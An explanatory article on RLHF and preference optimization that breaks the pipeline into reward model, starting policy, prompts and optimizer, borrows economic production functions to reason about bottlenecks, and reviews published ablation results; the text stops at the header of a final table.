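# Finding the bottleneck in RLHF when better components stop producing better models

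## What are the parts of a preference-optimization pipeline?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. In the standard version, developers use the judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The broader term, preference optimization, also includes methods that learn from the same kind of judgments without a reward model.

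Developers can work on each part of this pipeline separately, but improving one part doesn't always improve the final model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on a single preference dataset and another, of the same size, on a larger mixture. The reward model trained on the mixture scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, while the other scored 61.0. But the language model trained against the higher-scoring reward model averaged 61.6 on a suite of 11 benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for the one trained against the lower-scoring reward model. Both language models started from the same model, which averaged 56.8, so the training worked, but the large gain on RewardBench added no further improvement.

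### From demonstrations to a reward model

The usual recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the pretrained model to reproduce those responses word by word. This teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing it with whatever text might plausibly follow it on the web. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the fine-tuned model is the *starting policy*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts this stage at about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT and about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024.

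Models trained only on demonstrations usually do worse than models that are then trained against a reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this partly to exploration, since a policy that samples responses and gets scores for them can find better ones than any in the demonstrations. Demonstrations are also expensive, and a person can often tell which of two answers is clearer or kinder without being able to write the ideal one. The next stage therefore collects only comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The annotator doesn't have to be human. Of the 14 preference datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared, some have human labels, some were built from votes on web forums, and some were labelled by other language models. The datasets range from about 7,000 to 500,000 examples.

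To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the layer that outputs words and put in its place one that outputs a single number. They often begin from the fine-tuned model itself, so the reward model and the policy may share an ancestor, and the two components are then not wholly independent even before policy training begins. The link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$ to

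$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training then minimizes the negative log-probability of the labels that the annotators actually gave:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

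A pair with a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13 if the order is right and 2.13 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes dominate the loss.

Only differences between scores enter this formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that comparisons therefore cannot fix the absolute level of the reward. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. *Reward accuracy*, the common summary of a reward model's quality, discards even more information. It is the share of response pairs that the model puts in the same order as the human labels (or whatever standard replaces them), so it ignores how far apart the scores are.

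### Training the policy

Policy training needs a further set of prompts, which don't need reference answers or labels. The InstructGPT developers used about 31,000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one advantage of separating reward learning from policy training, because the policy can train on unlabelled prompts once the reward model has been trained on the labelled data. The separation also lets developers evaluate the reward model on its own, as in the RewardBench result.

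Training runs in a loop. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The next batch comes from the changed policy. Responses of this sort are *on-policy*, as opposed to responses from another model or from a fixed dataset. What the loop tries to maximize is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

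Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the response $y$ is sampled from the policy given prompt $x$. The first term is therefore the average score of the policy's responses. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the starting policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each nat subtracts from the objective. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Back to Basics* that without any penalty, the policy's text loses coherence.

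The objective has an exact solution, although no optimizer reaches it perfectly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal trained policy is the starting policy, reweighted. If one response scores 0.5 higher than another and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7; if $\beta$ is 0.1, by about 148. A response to which the starting policy gives almost no probability needs an enormous score to become common. (Multiplying every score by ten would leave reward accuracy untouched and would have the same effect here as cutting $\beta$ to a tenth.) The formula holds the starting policy, the reward model and the strength of optimization in one product, and the prompts decide where developers apply it.

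The score $r$ is a *proxy reward*, an estimate of what developers want. The *gold reward* is the score given by human judgment or, in many experiments, by a stronger model used in its place. Training raises the proxy reward. Whether the gold reward also rises depends on how closely the two match on the responses the policy comes to produce. Training past the point where they match leads to overoptimization.

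Developers usually repeat these stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that they update preference data, prompts and reward models in rounds, and Lambert counts five rounds of RLHF for Meta's Llama 2. When the policy has changed so much that the reward model no longer scores its output accurately, developers can collect comparisons of the newer output and update the reward model.

### The optimizers

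Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the standard optimizer of early RLHF. It treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, so PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to estimate from a partial response how much reward is still to come. The difference between what happened and what the critic predicted is the *advantage*, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. PPO reuses each batch for several updates and clips them to keep them from going too far. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference policy as the four models in this set-up.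 Only the policy and the critic change during training.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) drops the critic. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. RLOO treats the whole response as one action and doesn't use clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues, who brought the method to RLHF, argue that PPO's safeguards come from settings where a policy starts random, whereas a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their PPO runs, clipping applied to less than 5% of the loss on average.

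Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also replaces the critic with a group of responses to one prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, RLOO gives them advantages of −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4, and GRPO gives them −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If the gaps between the rewards were ten times smaller, RLOO's advantages would shrink by the same factor, but GRPO's would stay the same because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The division doesn't help when all the rewards are equal, because every advantage is then zero and the prompt affects the policy only through the KL term. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes this for problems that all or none of the samples solve.

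Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model as well. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward, which comes out as $\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, that term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

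DPO in this form trains on the fixed pairs in the preference data and never samples from the policy. It therefore takes little compute, but it can't use a better reward model or a new set of unlabelled prompts.

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy against it. The policy writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This takes extra compute on every query instead of in a training run.

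| Method | Source of the signal | Critic | Reference policy | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model or checker | Yes | Yes | Separate set, no labels | On-policy |
| RLOO | Reward model or checker | No | Yes | Separate set, no labels | On-policy, several per prompt |
| GRPO | Reward model or checker | No | Yes | Separate set, no labels | On-policy, several per prompt |
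| DPO | Preference pairs | No | Yes | Those in the preference data | Fixed pairs |
| Best-of-N | Reward model or checker | No | No | The user's own | $N$ from an unchanged policy |

### Learned rewards and checked rewards

The checker in the table is a program that returns 1 if a response is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can do this for mathematics problems with known answers and coding tasks with tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on that signal, with no preference data or reward model. According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO then needs only two models, the policy and the reference.

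Much of the recent work on how reinforcement learning scales uses rewards from automatic checkers, and its results only partly carry over to preference training. Liu and colleagues argue that the main difficulty differs between the two. In preference training, the learned reward is estimated from noisy and conflicting judgments, so the main concern is error in the reward. A checker makes few errors, but correct responses to hard problems may be so rare that the policy seldom earns a reward. Studies that use checkers are therefore informative about starting policies, prompts and optimizers, but tell us very little about reward models. Checkers also leave a gap between the proxy and gold rewards, since passing the tests is a narrow part of what people want from code, and programs can't check qualities such as tact.

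In practice, the boundary between learned and verifiable rewards is blurry. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model trained on labels from rule-based answer checks. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models.

### How developers score the parts and the whole

Reward models are usually scored by their accuracy on a fixed set of labelled pairs, as on RewardBench. They can also be scored by best-of-N sampling. Ivison and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from the starting policy, used each reward model to select the best of the same 16, and scored the selected responses on those of their benchmarks that call for long answers. Any difference in the results came from the reward model alone. A starting policy can be tested on the same benchmarks as the finished one. Researchers often judge an optimizer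 by how much it increases proxy reward, sometimes relative to the resulting KL divergence. Training prompts are harder to evaluate because a prompt set has no accuracy, so Ivison and colleagues compared theirs by training policies on them and testing the policies.

The final model is tested on different material from the reward model. The 62.2 and the 61.6 are each the mean of six category averages, covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Other studies report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's response to another model's. Human judges are the standard, but they are slow and expensive, so a strong language model often replaces them. The reward model's own test, RewardBench, measures whether it correctly ranks pairs of responses from diverse sources, whereas during training it scores only what the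 current policy writes.

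## What does it mean for one component to limit the others?

A team can have a score for every part of its pipeline and still not know which part to improve next. Economists meet the same problem in a bakery that could buy another oven or hire another baker. They describe it with a *production function*, a rule that gives the output for every combination of inputs. For preference optimization the function would be

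$$Y = F(\text{reward},\ \text{policy},\ \text{prompts},\ \text{optimizer}),$$

where $Y$ is the quality of the finished model, and the inputs are the quality of the reward model, the starting policy, the training prompts and the optimizer with its settings. Nobody can write this function down. But to say that one component limits the others is to make a claim about its shape, and economists have worked out what different shapes imply.

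### Marginal products and cross-differences

The *marginal product* of a component is the change in $Y$ from a small improvement in that component while the others stay the same. The binding constraint is the component with the largest marginal product. Ivison and colleagues came close to measuring a marginal product with their two reward models, and in their pipeline higher RewardBench accuracy led to almost no improvement in $Y$. It might have helped more with a stronger starting policy or harder prompts, but changing the reward model alone can't show whether it would.

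To settle it, a team needs the *cross-difference*: the effect of improving two components together, minus the sum of their separate effects. Write $R$ and $P$ for the present reward model and starting policy, and $R'$ and $P'$ for better ones. With prompts and optimizer unchanged, the cross-difference is

$$\Delta_{RP} = \big[F(R',P') - F(R,P)\big] - \big[F(R',P) - F(R,P)\big] - \big[F(R,P') - F(R,P)\big].$$

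Suppose the current pipeline scores 60. The better reward model alone raises the score to 61, the better policy alone raises it to 63, and both together raise it to 67. The joint gain is 7 and the separate gains add up to 4, so the cross-difference is +3. The two components are complements, because the better reward model adds 4 points with the better policy but only 1 without it. If both together had reached only 63, the cross-difference would be −1 and they would be substitutes. That could happen if the better reward model mostly penalizes mistakes that the better policy no longer makes.

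Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos (2007), in *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices*, set a stricter standard. Two practices count as complements only if the cross-difference is never negative, whatever the levels of all the other practices, and is positive for at least one combination of them. In a pipeline with four inputs, a better reward model and a better policy might reinforce each other on hard prompts but not on prompts that the policy already answers well. An experiment on one prompt set would find only one of these results. Lokshin and colleagues show that testing inputs two at a time, without the three-way terms, can give biased answers. Their own test does better, but it is also less accurate when the data are noisy. In simulations with 1,000 observations, it was right 94% of the time when the practices explained about 90% of the variation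 in performance, and 63% of the time when they explained about 10%.

Comparing finished models from different laboratories is worse, because a laboratory with a good reward model usually also has a good starting policy, more compute and more staff. The best models will therefore combine good components whether or not the components help each other. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* makes the same point about firms, where several standard tests for complementarity are biased when researchers can't see everything that influenced the firms' choices.

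### What different production functions predict

The simplest model of a bottleneck is the fixed-proportions, or Leontief, function. A workshop with ten frames and twelve wheels can build six bicycles, and an eleventh frame doesn't help. In general, output is $Y = \min(x_1, x_2)$, where each input is measured by the output it can support. Liebig's law of the minimum applies the same rule to crops, whose yield is set by the nutrient in shortest supply relative to the plant's needs. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law for RLHF in which performance depends on the smaller of two inputs.

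In the Cobb–Douglas function, $Y = x_1^{a_1} x_2^{a_2}$, a 1% improvement in $x_1$ raises output by about $a_1$ percent, however weak or strong $x_1$ already is. The inputs are still complements, since more of one raises the marginal product of the other, but neither is a bottleneck in percentage terms.

These two functions differ in how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other, a firm that wants the same output at the lowest cost shifts its mix of inputs by $\sigma$ percent. For the bicycle workshop $\sigma$ is 0, because no price makes a frame do the work of a wheel. For Cobb–Douglas it is 1. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function covers these cases and everything between them:

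$$Y = \Big(\sum_i a_i x_i^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

The weights $a_i$ sum to one. *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (Bergstrom, 2015) shows that the function approaches Cobb–Douglas as $\rho$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $\rho$ approaches minus infinity. At $\rho = 1$, it is a weighted average, and the inputs are perfect substitutes.

If two equally weighted inputs are 0.9 and 0.6 and $\rho = -4$ (so $\sigma = 0.2$), raising each input to the power −4 gives 1.524 and 7.716. Their average is 4.620, so output is $4.620^{-1/4}$, or about 0.682. This is much closer to 0.6 than to 0.9 because the weaker input accounts for most of the average. Increasing the stronger input by 10%, to 0.99, adds about 1.4% to output, while increasing the weaker by 10%, to 0.66, adds about 8.0%. The table shows the effects of the same changes under the other forms.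 Its last column gives the cross-difference as a percentage of the starting output.

| Form | $\sigma$ | Starting output | Stronger input +10% | Weaker input +10% | Both +10% | Cross-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 0.600 | 0 | +10.0% | +10.0% | 0 |
| CES, $\rho=-4$ | 0.2 | 0.682 | +1.4% | +8.0% | +10.0% | +0.7 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 0.735 | +4.9% | +4.9% | +10.0% | +0.2 |
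| Perfect substitutes | Infinite | 0.750 | +6.0% | +4.0% | +10.0% | 0 |

The two zeros in the last column have different causes. With perfect substitutes, the separate gains always add. With fixed proportions, the weaker input remains weaker after both improve, so improving both does as much as improving the weaker one alone. If both inputs had started at 0.6, a 10% rise in either would have added nothing, but a 10% rise in both would have added 10%. A cross-difference near zero therefore does not rule out a hard bottleneck. The improvements may have been too small to close the gap between the inputs, so a team also has to look at the separate gains.

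Researchers have already applied these functions to language models, mostly to pretraining. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) assume that model quality is the minimum of one term for model size and one for training data. They justify this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that predicts pretraining loss from the same two inputs, but they calculate that its elasticity is about 0.76, which is far from a minimum. In the example above, that elasticity would make a 10% improvement worth 4.5% for the stronger input and 5.2% for the weaker, which is nearly Cobb–Douglas. Hao and Merrill call the minimum an idealization, and it makes their algebra tractable. But a team that took it literally would stop spending on the stronger input while that spending was still worth almost as much as spending on the weaker one.

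The word "complements" can also cause confusion, because Hao and Merrill, like many economists, use it for inputs when $\sigma$ is below 1, which is a different condition from a positive cross-difference. In the CES function above, doubling every input doubles the output, so small improvements never have a negative cross-difference, even when $\sigma$ is 2 or 10. Bergstrom also gives a more general version, with the exponent $k/\rho$ in place of $1/\rho$, where $k$ below 1 means that improving everything together brings diminishing returns. In that version, the cross-derivative (the cross-difference for very small steps) has the sign of $k-\rho$, so it can be negative. A researcher who fits the simpler version to a pipeline has assumed that the components are not substitutes in the sense of having a negative cross-difference, and estimating $\sigma$ cannot correct that assumption.

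*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models weak links another way, with a function named after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production consists of $n$ tasks, and the quality $q_i$ of each task is the average share of the product's full value that survives it. Output is proportional to all the $q_i$ multiplied together. With four tasks at 0.95, about 81% of the value survives. If one task drops to 0.6, only 51% does. The drop also reduces the gain from perfecting one of the other tasks from 4.3 percentage points to 2.7.

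Kremer's model multiplies the qualities of the four tasks, so a 1% improvement in any of them raises output by 1%, whereas under a minimum rule only improving the worst task would help. A bad task still matters more because it has more room to improve. Quality can't exceed 1, so a task at 0.6 can improve by two thirds, but a task at 0.95 can improve by only about a twentieth. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs don't make up for a good one, and that mistakes in different tasks are independent. Neither assumption fits RLHF well, because random errors by annotators partly cancel when there are many labels, and a reward model and a policy with a common ancestor may share blind spots.

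### How the constraint moves, and what it costs to relieve

Improving the weaker input makes it less of a constraint. In the CES example, a 10% improvement to that input adds 8.0% to output when it is at 0.6, and 4.4% when it is at 0.9, level with the other input. If the team raises it further to 1.0, another 10% adds 3.4%, while a 10% improvement to the neglected input, which is now the greater constraint, would add 5.5%. Under fixed proportions, the constraint would have shifted all at once when the two inputs drew level.

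A finding that the reward model isn't the bottleneck holds for the starting policy, prompts and optimizer used to measure it, and a new starting policy can reverse it. The component that brought last year's big gain may also well have stopped being the bottleneck, because that gain came from fixing it.

Marginal products also leave out cost. In the example, improving the weaker input by 10% brings about six times the gain of improving the stronger one by 10%. If it also costs ten times as much to pay for the labels, computing time or engineers' weeks, the money is better spent on the stronger input, even though the weaker one is the binding constraint. Bergstrom derives the general rule that a firm minimizing its costs should match the ratio of marginal products to the ratio of prices, so that the last dollar spent on each component brings the same gain. Hao and Merrill show that under fixed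 proportions, a profit-maximizing firm never buys a surplus of either input, since the surplus costs money and adds nothing. Preference-training teams can easily end up with a surplus anyway, because a strong open reward model is free to download. A team that uses one with a small starting policy hasn't wasted anything by having more reward quality than it can use.

### Where the analogy breaks down

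The elasticity of substitution depends on which scale the researcher uses to measure reward accuracy. Economists can mostly ignore units for inputs such as flour because, as Bergstrom notes, a percentage change in a quantity is the same in tons as in ounces. The constants that convert an input into common units "play no important role," according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions*. But reward accuracy can be measured on scales that no constant converts for every reward model. Going from 75% to 82.5% is a 10% improvement in raw accuracy, but a 30% improvement in accuracy above the 50% a reward model would get by guessing, from 25 points to 32.5.

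Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much such a choice can matter. They estimated how easily AI laboratories can substitute researchers for computing power, from 27 yearly observations of four firms. When they measured the second input as research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so the two inputs looked easy to exchange. When they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments that the compute could pay for, the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean fixed proportions. (The second estimate is fragile, as they say themselves. For lack of data they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, which amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed.)

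A starting policy is even harder to put on one scale. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can carry out each step a problem requires before reinforcement learning from whether it ever samples a complete solution. A model that can do every step but almost never combines them gets little reward to learn from, which is a different problem from being unable to do one of the steps. Models with these two problems can have the same average accuracy, so calling one policy "10% better" than another hides the difference that determines how training will go.

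The cross-difference avoids part of this problem. It requires two reward models, two starting policies and four training runs, but not a measure of how much better one reward model is than the other. However, it depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the final model's win rate is 10% with the old components, 20% with either new component alone and 40% with both. In percentage points, the cross-difference is +10, so the components are complements. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because each improvement doubles the win rate whether or not the other is present. The elasticity of substitution doesn't change with the scale of the output, but it does change with the scale of the inputs. No measure of complementarity is free of both choices, so a claim that two components are complements should specify the scale on which it holds.

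Another difficulty is that the policy is both an input to the pipeline and its output. Where developers train in rounds, the policy from one round is the starting policy of the next. Whitfill and Wu's model has a similar loop, since better algorithms help to produce better algorithms, and it makes the rate of improvement depend on the current level. A similar approach works here if $F$ describes a single round. One can also score the gain over the starting policy instead of the final quality. This changes the marginal product of the policy, since a better starting policy raises the final score even if training adds nothing. It does not change the cross-difference between reward model and policy, because the subtracted amount depends only on the policy.

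The loop also makes the phrase "while the others stay the same" ambiguous. A better policy writes different responses, and the reward model may rank them less accurately even though its weights haven't changed. A team deciding what to buy should hold the weights fixed, since that is the reward model it has. A researcher trying to find out why a pipeline stalled may need to hold the accuracy fixed, which is much harder.

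Marginal products can also be negative. In every function in the table, more of an input either helps or does nothing, but optimizing further against the proxy reward can lower the gold reward. This is the overoptimization that Aouad and colleagues set out to limit. A team can stop training early, but only if it can tell where the gold reward peaked, and it can't tell that from the proxy reward.

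The most common mistake, though, is to see a plateau and conclude that something else must be the bottleneck. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) observes that computer scientists seem to take complementary inputs for granted. Economists sometimes do the same. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) starts from a pretraining law of the form

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\phi} + B\,D^{-\phi},$$

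where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is compute and $D$ is data. With data fixed, no amount of compute brings the loss below a floor, and the paper takes this as evidence of strict complementarity. But the terms for compute and data simply add. Extra compute removes the same amount of loss whether data is scarce or plentiful, so on the scale of loss the cross-difference is exactly zero. Compute stops helping because its own term has shrunk to almost nothing.

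Joan Robinson made a similar inference in 1933. In a passage quoted in HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, she wrote that diminishing returns to one factor of production really amount to a limit on how far it can replace another. This is right if doubling every input doubles the output. In a bakery where that holds, a tenth oven adds less than the second only because there aren't enough bakers to use it. An RLHF pipeline need not have this property. A benchmark score stops at 100 however good the components are, and a reward model that already ranks nearly every pair correctly has little left to gain, whatever the other components are.

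Improving a second component will often raise the final score whether the components are complements or their contributions merely add. To tell the two cases apart, a team can check whether upgrades to the first component start to help again. Suppose a team's reward-model upgrades have stopped helping, and it brings in a stronger starting policy. If the two components are complements, the same reward-model upgrade that did nothing before now improves the score. If their contributions merely add, the stronger policy raises the score, but the reward-model upgrade still adds nothing.

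## What happened when studies changed the components one at a time?

In 2024, two research groups each took a working pipeline and changed its components one at a time. Newer models have since overtaken theirs, but their tables show how the effect of one upgrade depended on the others. Ivison and colleagues worked with TÜLU 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models, with policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters, to find out how much extra computing power helps.

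### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison and colleagues first varied the preference data, using DPO to train the same starting policy on each of 14 datasets. The policy averaged 56.8 on their benchmarks before this training. Afterward, its average ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models, to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated several qualities of each response separately. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes lowered the average mostly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

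Dataset size mattered surprisingly little. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 comparisons brought the average to 58.0, and training on HH-RLHF's 158,530 brought it to 58.1. The strength of the models that wrote the responses didn't matter much either. Subsets of UltraFeedback with responses from its strongest, middling and weakest models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the choice of which response to prefer matters more than the quality of the responses.

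They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 comparisons. PPO did better on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with an average of 0.7. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

They also trained 70B versions of the two 13B reward models that had produced similar policies despite very different RewardBench scores. At each size, they trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a six-dataset mixture about four times as large. The table gives the RewardBench scores, the gain from best-of-16 selection, and the results of PPO training. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and AlpacaEval 2 is a win rate judged by GPT-4.

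| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The best-of-16 gains differ by up to 4.5 points, but the final averages differ by only 1.2. Only the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved on the first row's average, and most of its 0.6-point gain came from GSM8K. GSM8K is half of one of the six categories in the average, so its five-point rise accounts for about 0.4 points of that gain. The average can also hide a large change in one skill. Replacing the smaller reward model trained on the mixture with the larger one raised AlpacaEval 2 by 5.9 points but the average by only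 0.2.

The comparison of reward model sizes also changed the KL penalty. Ivison and colleagues used a weaker penalty with the 70B reward models (a coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05) because it had worked better in pilot runs. When they varied the penalty, overall performance fell sharply under the 13B reward model as the penalty weakened, but held up much better under the 70B one. The 0.6-point difference therefore reflects the combined effect of the larger reward model and the weaker penalty it allowed.

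The prompt experiments gave the clearest sign that the effect of one component can depend on another. Ivison and colleagues trained policies on prompts from the GSM8K training set, on other math prompts, or on 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. With the GSM8K prompts and a 70B reward model, the best policy reached 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% before training. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, switching to prompts from outside UltraFeedback made the result worse, perhaps because that reward model had never learned to score answers to such prompts. The targeted prompts account for only 4 to 10.5 points of the 16-point rise, since policies trained with the two 70B reward models had already reached 58.0% and 51.5% on GSM8K using the full set of UltraFeedback prompts.

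When the aim was a good general model, changing the prompts didn't help. A new set the same size as UltraFeedback, but with more math and coding prompts, lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points under all four reward models. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already diverse enough, and that adding math and code left fewer prompts for everything else.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* ranks preference data first in importance, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The steps of its best recipe follow the same order. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the average score from 56.8 to 61.0, PPO raised it to 62.2, the 70B reward model raised it to 62.8, and the mixed prompts lowered it to 62.4. A co-author gives a similar account in *RLHF roundup*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, reporting that after the switch to PPO, neither a bigger reward model nor more reasoning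 prompts reliably improved the scores.

But the ranking also depends on which alternatives they tried. They could choose the best of 14 datasets, some of which did harm, but only the better of two algorithms. Their ranking also leaves out the starting policy, although they changed that too. Replacing TÜLU 2 13B with a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on the same data raised the final average from 62.8 to 65.8, a larger gain than PPO and the larger reward model had produced combined.

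### Samples per prompt, model size and more prompts

Hou and colleagues did most of their experiments on GLM4-9B, an open model from Zhipu AI. Their reward models learned from preference comparisons for chat and from right-or-wrong labels for math and code, so the training signal combined predicted preferences with predictions of whether a checker would mark an answer correct.

In one set of PPO runs, the policy generated 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses to each prompt. The batch size grew in proportion, so every run took the same number of training steps. Scores mostly rose with more responses per prompt, and the largest improvement was usually between 1 and 4. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, using 16 responses caused a marked drop.

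A 32B reward model trained better policies than a 9B one on all four reasoning benchmarks, which cover math, code and science. On AlignBench, the 9B reward model trained clearly better policies. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in the preference data. As in the TÜLU 2 experiments, the trained policies improved much less than the gains from best-of-N selection with the same reward models would suggest.

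Training the policy on more prompts didn't help for long. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and tracked the policies as they trained on them. The proxy reward rose throughout, but performance on math and coding benchmarks improved quickly at first, then levelled off. More prompts did help when training the reward model. For the same amount of data, reward models trained on more math questions chose better answers than those trained on more solutions to each question. Labels for each step of a solution also helped on math, but not consistently on science and coding, where the researchers had no such labels.

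PPO and GRPO scored almost the same. Their averages were never more than 0.3 points apart across two reward models and two sample counts, although GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and produced longer responses. The comparison is narrower than it sounds because Hou and colleagues modified both algorithms. Their PPO standardized the rewards within each prompt's group of responses, as GRPO does, and they shrank GRPO's negative rewards to stabilize it.

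In their most discussed result, preference training with a fixed 32B reward model raised the 9B policy's reasoning scores by an average of 4.4 points, but the 200B policy's by only 1.9. Ivison and colleagues report a similar pattern. With a 70B reward model, PPO added 6.0 points to TÜLU 2 13B, which started at 56.8, and 4.5 to the Llama 3 policy, which started at 61.3.

The fall from 4.4 to 1.9 shows that the larger policy gained less from preference training as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the reward model's effect. Hou and colleagues also used a 200B reward model, and the gains still shrank as the policy grew. That makes it less likely that the 32B reward model was simply too small to score a 200B policy's responses. A larger policy also starts with higher scores, so it has fewer mistakes left to correct.

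### Cross-differences from the published tables

Hou and colleagues report averages over five benchmarks for both reward models at 4 and 16 samples. From these we can calculate a cross-difference, which is the joint effect of two changes minus the sum of their separate effects. In the PPO runs, going from 4 to 16 samples raised the average from 52.3 to 53.0 with the 9B reward model, but only from 53.5 to 53.6 with the 32B one. The cross-difference is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. The table lists this and six other cross-differences.

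| Study | First change | Second change | First alone | Second alone | Both | Cross-difference |
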